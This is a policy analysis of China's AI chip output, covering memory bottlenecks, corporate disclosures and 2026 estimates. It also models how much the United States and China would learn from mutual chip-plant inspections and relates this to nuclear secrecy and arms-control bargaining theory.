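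Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of this memory before US export controls took full effect on 31 December 2024, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and that date. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile and lost a fifth of its chips in packaging, which would reduce the total to about 1 million finished 910Cs.

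Chinese memory makers could not replace this supply quickly. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the largest of them, to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026. With the same packaging losses, that is enough for 200,000 910Cs, while SMIC made enough dies for 311,000 in the worked example. Doubling SMIC's yield or giving Ascend twice as many wafers would therefore not increase the number of finished chips.

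If foreign memory is in stock, the biggest unknown is how SMIC divides up its wafers; otherwise, it is how much memory CXMT can make. Patel and colleagues thought memory supply was already limiting Huawei in 2025. They pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on TSMC's services or lithography machines.

CXMT's output is hard to estimate because it is changing quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would be using 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip. If CXMT's use of wafers rises steadily through 2026, that delay alone nearly halves the amount of memory available for chips finished that year. An analyst who misjudged the timing of the expansion by a few months would get the year's output badly wrong.

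Some memory is still smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies that allegedly supply restricted Samsung memory to China. It assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte and calls the estimate highly speculative.

Huawei has also found a way around the HBM limit for some of its chips. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The chip moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT, which uses HBM, so Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of running an AI model that depends least on memory speed. Inspectors who counted only HBM stacks would miss this chip.

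Even the source of Huawei's HBM was unclear in late 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier, and that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's model, in which CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend chips. The model's estimate of CXMT's output may be too high, or Huawei may have a source that outsiders have not identified.

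### What Chinese companies publish

Chinese securities rules require listed manufacturers to report their production, sales and inventory in physical units. Cambricon, an AI chip designer listed in Shanghai, disclosed in its 2025 annual report that it had produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436. Outsiders can therefore count Cambricon's output more directly than Nvidia's.

Cambricon's totals include some small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimated from their revenue that there were about 7,200, which leaves roughly 110,000 of the main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. The adjustment is only 6%, so even a large error in it would barely change the Siyuan 590 count. Cambricon does not name its customers, but it discloses that the largest provided 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. That fits independent reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000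 Siyuan 590s sold that year.

IDC's figure for Cambricon in 2025 was 116,000, very close to the company's own. The match would be good evidence for IDC's other estimates if IDC had reached its figure before Cambricon's annual report appeared, but IDC may have used the report.

Chinese law does not forbid a chip company to publish an exact count, as Cambricon has done. But Cambricon accounted for only about 7% of the AI chips that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, and the companies that shipped most of the rest disclose much less. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk expects more detail as other designers go public, since a prospectus may reveal how many chips a company has sold.

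Huawei is owned by its employees and has no listed shares. Its annual report breaks down revenue by broad business but doesn't give Ascend sales or the number of chips. Huawei discloses more about its designs, including a roadmap of future Ascend chips with their dates and expected performance. Even if it published Ascend revenue, analysts would have trouble converting that into a number of chips, because prices change. Huxiu reports that the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000. An analyst who divided revenue by the old price would overestimate the number of chips by about a third.

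SMIC, which is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, publishes its revenue, total capacity, wafer shipments and plant utilisation every quarter. Its total capacity passed 1 million wafers a month in 2025, but SMIC counts in 200-millimetre wafers, with each 300-millimetre wafer counting as 2.25. On that measure, SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers would be about a tenth of the total. If Ascend took a tenth of those, it would account for 1% of SMIC's capacity, and even a doubling would not be visible in the company-wide figures.

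Until 2022, SMIC broke down its revenue for investors by generation of manufacturing process, which let outsiders follow sales of its more advanced chips. It then switched to a less useful breakdown by wafer diameter. SMIC also never announced when it began making 7-nanometre chips. The public found out in 2022, when TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining machine that contained one.

CXMT published little until December 2025, when it filed a prospectus to list its shares in Shanghai. Its published accounts cover the whole company, and most of its business is ordinary memory. Epoch AI estimates HBM's share of CXMT's wafer capacity at about 9% in 2026. The accounts could therefore show a record year whether HBM output rose sharply or not at all.

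Several Chinese laws limit what these companies can reveal and what outsiders can safely ask. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science, technology and economic development as well as defence. Since July 2025, rules from the securities regulator have set out how listed companies may delay or omit disclosures that involve state or trade secrets. Cambricon could perhaps use these rules to stop publishing its production if the government decided the number was sensitive. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, so American officials cannot simply demand SMIC's production records.

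Analysts take some personal risk as well. In 2023 China widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover obtaining any documents or data that relate to national security, without saying exactly which ones do. The same year, state security officers raided Capvision, a company that arranged paid conversations between investors and industry experts. Investors use such conversations to learn about yields and orders, and the raid probably made engineers less willing to talk.

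### Estimates for 2026

Huawei's output grew quickly in 2026, but estimates of it still differed. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, compared with 678,000 from Nvidia, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave a different account in September. He said that Ascend's share of the Chinese market had passed Nvidia's on the data Huawei could count, but gave neither a percentage nor a method. Huawei may have been counting later months or measuring something other than the number of chips. Xu also said that Huawei was shipping as many chips as it could make, according to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). If so, IDC's shipment count should be a fair guide to production.

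For the whole of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. The Wall Street Journal reported the same number as Huawei's own expectation. Epoch AI divides the total by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
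| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the estimate depends on a chip that does not use HBM, and another third depends on foreign memory. To reach the total, Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half of the year, about 60% more than IDC counted in the first half. That is possible because the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter, but IDC's first-half count does not confirm the estimate.

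The first-half figure shows how wrong a careful forecast can be. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that, without more foreign HBM, Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026. By IDC's count, Huawei shipped nearly twice that many in six months. Patel and colleagues were probably right that HBM was scarce, but they assumed that foreign supplies would be gone by the end of 2025 and did not allow for several hundred thousand Ascends built without HBM.

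Forecasts for the industry also depend on what counts as an AI chip. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million "high-end" chips in 2026, a rise of 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, when IDC counted 1.65 million from Chinese companies. The difference may be mostly weaker chips that DIGITIMES leaves out. IDC's count includes 265,000 chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, which ChinaTalk rates at only about 0.15 H100-equivalents each. By ChinaTalk's ratings, five T-Head chips would match one 910C.

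Adding up computing power instead of chips avoids that problem, but the results are still uncertain. ChinaTalk estimated that China's own companies had supplied AI chips with the total computing power of 904,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how powerful the chips are, which an inspector could not determine by counting them.

Huawei's statements occasionally provide a minimum count. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its large 910C systems. The standard version, CloudMatrix 384, contains 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would hold 384,000. The minimum would be lower if some of the systems were smaller. Either way, it is too low to show whether Bernstein or SemiAnalysis was right about 2025.

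### What governments may know

The American government may have a much better estimate than any of these. Its intelligence agencies can intercept communications and recruit people inside companies, and its officials can ask TSMC and equipment makers for unpublished information. ChinaTalk hopes that Washington secretly keeps a credible count of China's computing power. If it does, American officials would learn less from inspections than the public disagreement suggests.

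The figures officials have cited are not very reassuring. Six months after Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips, the White House decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. According to the House Select Committee on China, which opposed the sales, officials reportedly considered estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. The two figures are for different years, and capacity can grow, but each also suited the policy of the people using it. The low figure supported the claim that export controls were working, and the high one supported the claim that withholding American chips would achieve little.

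The Commerce Department does not seem to have settled the matter since. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to more than double funding for export control enforcement and to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. The prepared statement included no new estimate of Huawei's output.

Sophgo's orders are perhaps the best public test of what American intelligence knew. TSMC made the dies in Taiwan, where the United States has far better access than in China. Yet Huawei obtained 2.9 million of them, and the scheme became public only after a private company took apart one of the finished chips. American agencies may have known earlier and kept quiet to protect a source. If they did not know, they had missed the main supply of dies for China's most important AI chip.

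## A worked calculation of what each side would learn

Equal inspections would probably shrink American uncertainty by a larger factor than Chinese uncertainty, and leave the two countries about equally well informed in percentage terms. In absolute amounts of computing power, though, China could remove more uncertainty than the United States and still have far more left, because American-designed chips have much more computing power in total.

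Both results come from a short calculation. Its inputs are round numbers, chosen only for illustration and loosely based on how well outsiders can estimate each country's output today.

### The formula

Suppose that before any inspection China can estimate American chip output to within 15%, while the United States can estimate Chinese output only to within a factor of two. Suppose also that inspectors from either country can count the other's chips to within 5%. Each of these ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true number. "Within 15%" means between the estimate divided by 1.15 and the estimate multiplied by 1.15, and "within a factor of two" means between half the estimate and double.

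Errors of this kind are easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are steps of the same size. If the errors on that scale follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the information gain is:

information gain = ½ × log₂(1 + prior variance ÷ inspection variance)

The prior variance measures how uncertain a country was before the inspection, and the inspection variance measures how inaccurate the inspectors' count is. A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The standard deviation is the distance on the logarithmic scale from the middle of the 90% interval to its edge, divided by 1.645. The symbol log₂ means the logarithm to base 2. For example, log₂ 8 is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The ½ undoes the squaring in the variances.

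The answer is in bits. A gain of one bit means the interval is half as wide as before on the logarithmic scale, and a gain of two bits means it is a quarter as wide.

For the two countries in the example, the formula gives:

- **China:** ½ × log₂(1 + 0.00722 ÷ 0.00088) = ½ × log₂ 9.2 = 1.6 bits
- **United States:** ½ × log₂(1 + 0.1776 ÷ 0.00088) = ½ × log₂ 203 = 3.8 bits

Each country would then combine the inspectors' count with its earlier estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

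1 ÷ remaining variance = 1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ inspection variance

This leaves China with an error of about 4.7% and the United States with about 5.0%. China's interval has shrunk to a third of its former width and the American interval to a fourteenth, but China is still very slightly better informed.

The United States gains more only because it started out knowing less, and the two countries can reach equal knowledge only if it does gain more. Its interval was about five times as wide as China's, and the inspections closed nearly all of that gap. If negotiators insisted that both countries gain the same 1.6 bits, they would have to make the American inspections worse until the United States was left with an error of about 26%.

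The formula also assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the earlier estimate. If both relied on the same falsified records, for example, the inspections would add less information than the formula implies.

### Changing the starting estimates

The size of the American advantage depends heavily on what each government already knows. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

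| Assumption | China's gain | China's remaining error | US gain | US remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.6 bits | 4.7% | 3.8 bits | 5.0% |
| US already knows Chinese output to within 17% | 1.6 bits | 4.7% | 1.8 bits | 4.8% |
| China knows American output only to within a factor of 1.5 | 3.1 bits | 5.0% | 3.8 bits | 5.0% |
| Both already know to within 5% | 0.5 bits | 3.5% | 0.5 bits | 3.5% |
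| Inspectors' count is accurate only to within 33% | 0.2 bits | 13% | 1.4 bits | 30% |

The 17% in the second row is the width of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei's computing power in 2025. If American officials knew Chinese output that precisely, they would learn barely more from inspections than Chinese officials would. But Epoch AI calls its ranges for the number of Huawei chips "relatively unprincipled" because they aren't based on a revenue model. For anyone relying on public evidence, a factor of two may better describe the uncertainty.

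China's starting estimate could also be worse than 15%. Most of Epoch AI's intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Beijing might be that uncertain about the American total if it distrusted the companies' accounts or worried mainly about the chips they make for themselves. It would then gain 3.1 bits, nearly as much as the United States.

If intelligence agencies on both sides could already count to within 5%, each country would gain only half a bit of information. The gains would be equal, but the two countries would have much less reason to hold inspections.

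In the first four rows, the two countries finish with almost the same error wherever they started, because an accurate count outweighs any earlier estimate. In the last row, as in the earlier example, inspectors know the exact number of wafers but not how many chips survive testing, which leaves them uncertain by about a third in either direction. That count is too imprecise to outweigh what each country already knew, and the United States would end up with more than twice China's error, so equal access produces roughly equal knowledge only if the inspections are accurate.

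### Plants that inspectors do not see

Inspectors may not be able to visit every plant. Suppose they count the chips from plants that make 80% of each country's output and learn nothing about the other 20%. American officials would know the output of the uninspected Chinese plants only to within a factor of two. If it were twice their estimate, total Chinese output would be about 20% higher than they thought. Chinese officials would know the output of the uninspected American plants to within 15%, which is 3% of total American output.

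| Share of output that inspectors count | How far Chinese output could exceed the US estimate | How far American output could exceed China's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 8% |

These figures treat the errors for visited and unvisited plants as independent. They suggest that the United States needs nearly complete access to catch up with China. If inspectors couldn't visit plants making 5% of Chinese output, those plants would add as much uncertainty as all the counting errors at the plants they did visit. Losing access to a fifth of American output would barely increase China's uncertainty.

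Geography could create the opposite problem if equal access covered only plants on each country's own soil. Chinese inspectors would miss the packaging plants in Taiwan where most American-designed AI chips are finished. China would gain close to zero bits of information and still have an error of about 15%, while the United States could reduce its error to 5%. China could reasonably reject such a deal even though it would give both sides the same formal rights.

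Giving each side the same number of visits is a problem when one country has more plants. Suppose each side may make ten visits a year, and one country has five plants while the other has twenty. Inspectors can count every plant's output twice in the first country, but in the second they can count only half the plants once and must estimate the rest from that sample. If the standard deviation of the plants' output is half their average, a random sample of ten gives the total to within about 18%, before any counting errors. If the twenty plants were Chinese, the American gain would fall from 3.8 bits to about 2, and if they were American, China would gain only about a third of a bit. Inspectors would do better if they knew in advance which plants were the largest and visited those.

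Random visits are more useful for testing declarations. If each of the twenty plants must declare its output and one declaration is false, ten visits have a 50% chance of including that plant. If three declarations are false, the chance of visiting at least one of those plants rises to 89%. Random visits can therefore deter cheating that involves several plants, but they are much less effective against cheating concentrated in one.

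The formula does not fit secret plants. A secret plant either exists or does not, so the error it causes does not follow a bell curve. Suppose American inspectors have counted everything at the declared Chinese plants to within 5%, and there is a 10% chance that a secret plant adds another 30%. The top of the 90% interval then jumps from 5% above the estimate to about 30% above it. If the chance of a secret plant is 4% instead, the top moves only to about 7%. The additional 30% then lies outside the interval, and officials who looked only at the interval could easily overlook it.

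More visits to declared plants would do little to show whether a secret one existed, unless the inspectors noticed wafers or memory going missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret plants are infeasible today, so for now the bigger worry is probably secret stores of parts or finished chips.

### Percentages and absolute numbers

The 15% error applies to a much larger number than the factor-of-two error does. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for American-designed chips in 2025 add up to more than 10 million H100-equivalents, even after the correction for Amazon's Trainium2 and with most of the last quarter missing for Nvidia and Google. An error of 15% on 10 million is 1.5 million, nearly three times the 530,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei made that year.

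The gap was wider by the end of the year. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments for the last quarter of 2025 totaling about 4.4 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, against 132,000 for Huawei. A 15% error in the four companies' total for that quarter would be about 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei produced in all of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. The next table applies the original example to these two companies. Both countries have other chip designers, but including them would not change the comparison much.

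| | China's estimate of Nvidia's output | US estimate of Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Range before inspection | 20.0–26.5 million | 440,000–1.76 million |
| Range after inspection | 22.0–24.1 million | 838,000–924,000 |
| Reduction in the width of the range | 4.3 million | 1.2 million |
| Information gain | 1.6 bits | 3.8 bits |

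By this measure China gains about three and a half times as much as the United States, but it is also left with far more uncertainty. After a successful inspection, Nvidia's output could still be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents higher than China believed, which is more than Huawei's entire output. Huawei's output could be about 44,000 higher than the United States believed, which is 0.2% of Nvidia's output.

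To reduce its own margin to 44,000, China would have to count Nvidia's output to within 0.2%. If each count were accurate to 5% and the errors were independent, its inspectors would need to take the average of about 650 counts. Averaging probably would not work, because some errors, such as a mislabelled type of chip, would recur in every count, so the inspectors would have to record chips individually.

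The comparison would change if it counted chips instead of computing power. Epoch AI expects 5.9 million chips from Nvidia and 1.5 million from Huawei in 2026. A 15% error in the Nvidia figure would be about 885,000 chips, well below Huawei's total. China's uncertainty would therefore look much less serious under a treaty that capped the number of chips than under one that capped computing power.

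H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because they compare only how many 8-bit operations per second each chip can theoretically perform. Huawei's chips do better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which they move data to and from memory. But even if every Nvidia chip had only the bandwidth of a B300, 15% of Nvidia's total bandwidth would still be nearly twice Huawei's. Huawei's software is also less mature, so its chips probably fall further behind in practice than their specifications suggest.

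### When ratios matter and when differences do

Ratios are the right measure for deciding which country is ahead. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei makes roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's output in 2026 is 6% of Nvidia's. The United States could be wrong about Huawei's output by a factor of two and still be certain that Nvidia was far ahead, so the 3.8 bits would be of little use for deciding which country is ahead.

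Inspections would be very useful for checking a limit on China's production. If American officials knew Huawei's output only to within a factor of two, Huawei could double it and they couldn't be sure that anything had changed. After inspections, they would probably notice an increase of 10%. Relative precision also matters for rules that require each country to cut production by the same percentage, because an official checking a 20% cut needs to measure changes smaller than that.

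Differences matter when a fixed amount of computing power is enough to do something dangerous. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a maximum size for training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose a company could connect all the chips that inspectors might have missed, and run them at 40% of that speed:

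- The 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia might have made without China's knowledge would finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four weeks.
- The 44,000 that Huawei might have made without American knowledge would take almost two years.
- Either group of chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day.

The two countries have almost the same percentage error in this example, but under the looser limit only China has to worry about a secret training run finishing within weeks. Under the stricter limit, neither country could rely on a production count accurate to 5%. Both would also need ways to find hidden data centres or check what known chips were doing.

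Differences also matter when a country compares its rival's possible secret chips with its own supply. Chinese planners could treat an unexplained million H100-equivalents as an American reserve larger than Huawei's annual output. American planners would probably care much less about an unexplained 44,000. China may therefore gain more from inspections than its 1.6 bits suggest, although it could still refuse them to protect its secrets.

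But the American lead would remain even with a better count. If Nvidia made exactly 23 million H100-equivalents and China knew it, China would still be about 22 million behind. An extra million secret chips might make little difference to a country already that far behind. They would matter more under an agreement that brought the two countries' permitted totals closer together, because they could then determine which country was ahead.

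### How accurate a count has to be

AI safety researchers have discussed a simpler deal, in which each country destroys a fixed share of its AI chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has been destroyed, but it is much harder to check that a working chip is not being used for forbidden research. However, nobody can verify that a country has destroyed 90% of its chips without knowing how many it had.

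Suppose a country has 100 chips and may keep 10, but inspectors fail to find another 5. It ends up with 15 chips, 50% more than the agreement intended. If inspectors instead destroy 90% of the 95 chips they find, 9.5 of those remain, and the 5 they missed bring the total to 14.5. In either case, a 5% error in the original count becomes an error of about 50% in the number of chips left.

For a fixed allowance, the rule is:

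excess over the allowance = share of the stock missed ÷ share the country may keep

Deeper cuts require a more accurate count. If each country may keep only 1% of its chips and the count misses 5% of them, a country is left with six times its allowance. Negotiators could not solve this by demanding more destruction, since even destroying every declared chip would leave the hidden ones untouched. Destroying old AI chips would also sacrifice their remaining civilian uses, whereas dismantling surplus nuclear warheads sacrifices little of civilian value.

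The researcher who suggested the deal expected that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's chip stock to within 5%, which would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. This was partly because ordinary business records would exist from before anyone had a reason to hide chips. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the agencies would do better than independent researchers over the next few years, citing the large disagreements about Huawei's production.

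A gap of 5% is plausible on public evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. Those chips may not be hidden, but a country could hide chips within a gap of that size.

If the United States and China each hid 5% of their chips, the United States would hide about seven times as much computing power as China. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, which can be treated as 72 units and 10 units. After a 90% cut, the United States should have 7.2 units and China 1. Hiding 5% of the original chips would give the United States another 3.6 units, more than three times China's whole allowance, and would give China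 another 0.5. A rule that tolerated the same 5% error on both sides would therefore favour the country with more chips.

To keep the excess to a tenth of the allowance after a 90% cut, inspectors could miss no more than 1% of the stock. Visits to chip plants alone would not achieve this, because after two years at recent growth rates, chips made before the visits began would still be about 16% of all the computing power ever produced. Even if inspectors counted every new chip, they could miss no more than about 6% of the older ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement, if they tracked every new chip from then on.

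Counts can be less accurate when the cuts are smaller. If each country destroyed half of its chips, a missing 5% would leave it with 55% of its original stock instead of 50%, a tenth more than intended.

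## China's nuclear secrecy and the cost of being inspected

Accurate inspections could give the United States and China roughly equal knowledge of each other's chip output. China might still refuse them, because inspectors counting chips would see much else. Its government has made a similar choice about nuclear weapons, never announcing how many it has despite having had them since 1964 and facing years of foreign criticism.

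The nuclear record is only indirect evidence about chip plants, because the Chinese arguments for secrecy described below are about weapons.

### What China discloses

The American government sometimes publishes the size of its nuclear stockpile. It had 3,748 warheads in September 2023, as Liang Xiao (2024) noted in *A Small Nuclear Arsenal Is Far From Enough*, published in the Chinese magazine *Beijing Review*. China's stockpile is known only from outside estimates. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, cites about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. The United States has about six times as many, but Semafor reports a projection that China will have more than 1,000 by 2030.

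China's State Council Information Office defended the country's nuclear secrecy in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It argued that each country should decide how open to be in light of its own security. It considered openness about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind, and its main example was China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

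In April 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that "inappropriate transparency" could undermine stability. The ministry also ruled out three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia for now, because China's force is much smaller than theirs. The next month, in the *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), Chinese diplomats asked for transparency measures on a "voluntary and equal basis" and for the countries with the largest arsenals to make cuts first. Equal access to chip plants would involve identical obligations, which is evidently not what the diplomats meant by "equal".

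In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, told a Russian newspaper that America's "hostile policies" obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal, as Lo reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

China lets foreign inspectors into its factories. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. According to the State Council Information Office, no other country has received as many. China has also opened 30 nuclear facilities, including a uranium enrichment plant, to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But these inspectors work for international organisations. Inspectors under a chip agreement might be American officials, and nothing in this record suggests that China would welcome them.

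### Why the weaker side fears openness more

Wu had earlier surveyed Chinese thinking on secrecy in a chapter of Carnegie's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection of essays by Chinese experts. Most of the scholars in the survey believe that only strong countries can safely be open. In their view, the United States loses nothing by announcing its warhead count because its arsenal is so large, whereas China would make its small arsenal easier to destroy if it revealed how many warheads it had and where they were.

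A surprise attack that destroyed 95% of a country's warheads would leave the United States with about 187 and China with 30. In 2015, it would have left China with 13. An attacker who does not know how many warheads China has cannot be sure how many would survive, and that doubt may be enough to deter an attack.

Many Chinese scholars also think that trust must come before transparency. They point out that the United States does not worry about British warheads, because Britain is an ally. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng suspect that Washington gains most when a rival refuses its demands for openness, because it can then use the refusal to discredit the rival.

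China's experience with nuclear testing added to this suspicion. By the time China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. The treaty set the same rule for both, but Wu argues that it held China's weapons at a low technical level. Chinese officials could object to an equal limit on chip production for a similar reason.

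Some Chinese experts favour more openness. Yang Chengjun thinks excessive secrecy shows a lack of confidence. Li Bin expected that as China's weapons became harder to destroy, their safety would come to depend on hiding their locations rather than their number, so China could publish the size of its arsenal at little risk. Li may still be proved right, but the arsenal has more than doubled since 2015 and the government has not published a total.

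According to Wu's Carnegie chapter, Western scholars put more weight on capabilities than on promises, because a government may lie about its intentions and can change them much faster than its forces. China says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but it gives no number or way to calculate one. According to Xiaodon Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026), China has built 320 new missile silos, and American intelligence believes about a third of those at its new bases now hold missiles.

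Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, complained in February 2026 that China was expanding its nuclear arsenal "without transparency or any indication of China's intent or end point" (Dawn, *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal*). In April he called the expansion "mysterious and opaque" and said that Washington had sent Beijing detailed proposals, including some on transparency (Yeaw, 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

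### Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general explanation for refusals like China's. They argue that inspectors who check compliance also learn things that their government can use against the host. Arms control agreements are rare even though rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

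Their model has two states, a host that might arm in secret and an inspecting state that wants to prevent it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The inspecting state either offers to settle their disputes on certain terms or starts a conflict, which could be a war, an arms race or sanctions.
2. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If the host accepts, it decides whether to arm secretly. This costs money and may not work.
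4. If the arming works, both sides know at once. If it fails, the inspecting state may still detect the attempt, and inspections make that more likely.

A deal survives only if neither side would do better by breaking it. For the host, leaving out the lower value it places on later rewards, the condition is:

chance that cheating comes to light × value the deal saves ≥ chance that arming works × gain from new arms − cost of arming

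Suppose a deal saves the two sides 10 points that they would otherwise waste on conflict. The host loses 1 point by arming, and gains 65 points if arming succeeds, which happens 10% of the time. Its expected gain from cheating is then 0.1 × 65 − 1 = 5.5 points. The host is deterred only if cheating comes to light at least 55% of the time. Successful arming accounts for 10 of those 55 percentage points, so the inspecting state must detect at least half of the failed attempts, which make up the other 90% of attempts.

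If satellites and spies can already detect half of violations, the two sides need no inspections. Coe and Vaynman think the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars because they didn't need inspections. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so every navy could count its rivals' ships without visiting them.

The second condition concerns the inspecting state. The more its inspectors see, the better it would do in a conflict, and at some point it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. The host can also expel the inspectors and arm openly. A deal is possible only if:

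inspecting state's value from conflict + host's value from expelling inspectors and arming ≤ total value to be shared

In the example, the host needs 5.5 of the 10 points saved to make keeping the deal worthwhile, so inspections can improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict by at most 4.5 points.

Suppose satellites and spies detect 30% of failed attempts. If each further 10 percentage points of detection improves the inspecting state's prospects by 1 point, inspections can raise detection to 75% before the host is in danger. Any level between 50% and 75% would work. If each 10 percentage points brings 3 points of advantage, the limit is 45%. The minimum is then higher than the maximum, and no inspection scheme satisfies both sides. (The full model is a little more complicated, because the minimum itself changes with what the inspections reveal.)

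The obstacle to a deal is the other information that inspectors pick up while checking for cheating. If they learned only whether the host was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was.

How much inspectors learn depends on the host. Coe and Vaynman compare two states. In the first, the press is free and civilian companies with no security role run the inspected sites, so inspectors learn little that outsiders could not already read. In the second, the government controls the press and the military runs the sites, so inspectors may discover the condition of other weapons or the extent of corruption or discontent among officers. The second state therefore takes a much greater risk by accepting the same inspections.

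The United States resembles the first state. China controls its press as the second state does, but its chip plants belong mostly to companies, some of them listed on stock exchanges. The comparison also leaves out trade secrets, so openness could harm the Americans and their partners. TSMC's manufacturing methods would be worth a great deal to SMIC, and Chinese inspectors might take some of them back to China.

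Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest that states sometimes refuse inspections to hide weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was counting on British help against Germany. The Soviet Union similarly feared that American inspectors and aircraft would expose its weakness.

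Iraq suffered far more for its refusal. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so mainly to protect his own life. The palaces that inspectors wanted to search were also his homes, and the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of forbidden weapons, which Iraq no longer had. Coe and Vaynman claim that fully open inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That is hard to know, since the US government also wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, but the case shows that a rival can easily misread a refusal.

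### What inspectors would learn in a Chinese chip plant

Officials in Beijing could have their own reasons for hiding what China's chip plants contain. An American inspector might see several things there that Washington could use, most of them unnecessary for counting finished chips.

| What inspectors might see | Needed for a count? | How Washington could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips leaving a packaging plant | Yes | To estimate China's new computing power |
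| Share of dies that fail | No | To judge how far SMIC is behind TSMC |
| Packaging lines standing idle for lack of memory | No | To decide which export controls to tighten |
| Makers' marks on memory stacks | No | To find companies supplying restricted memory |
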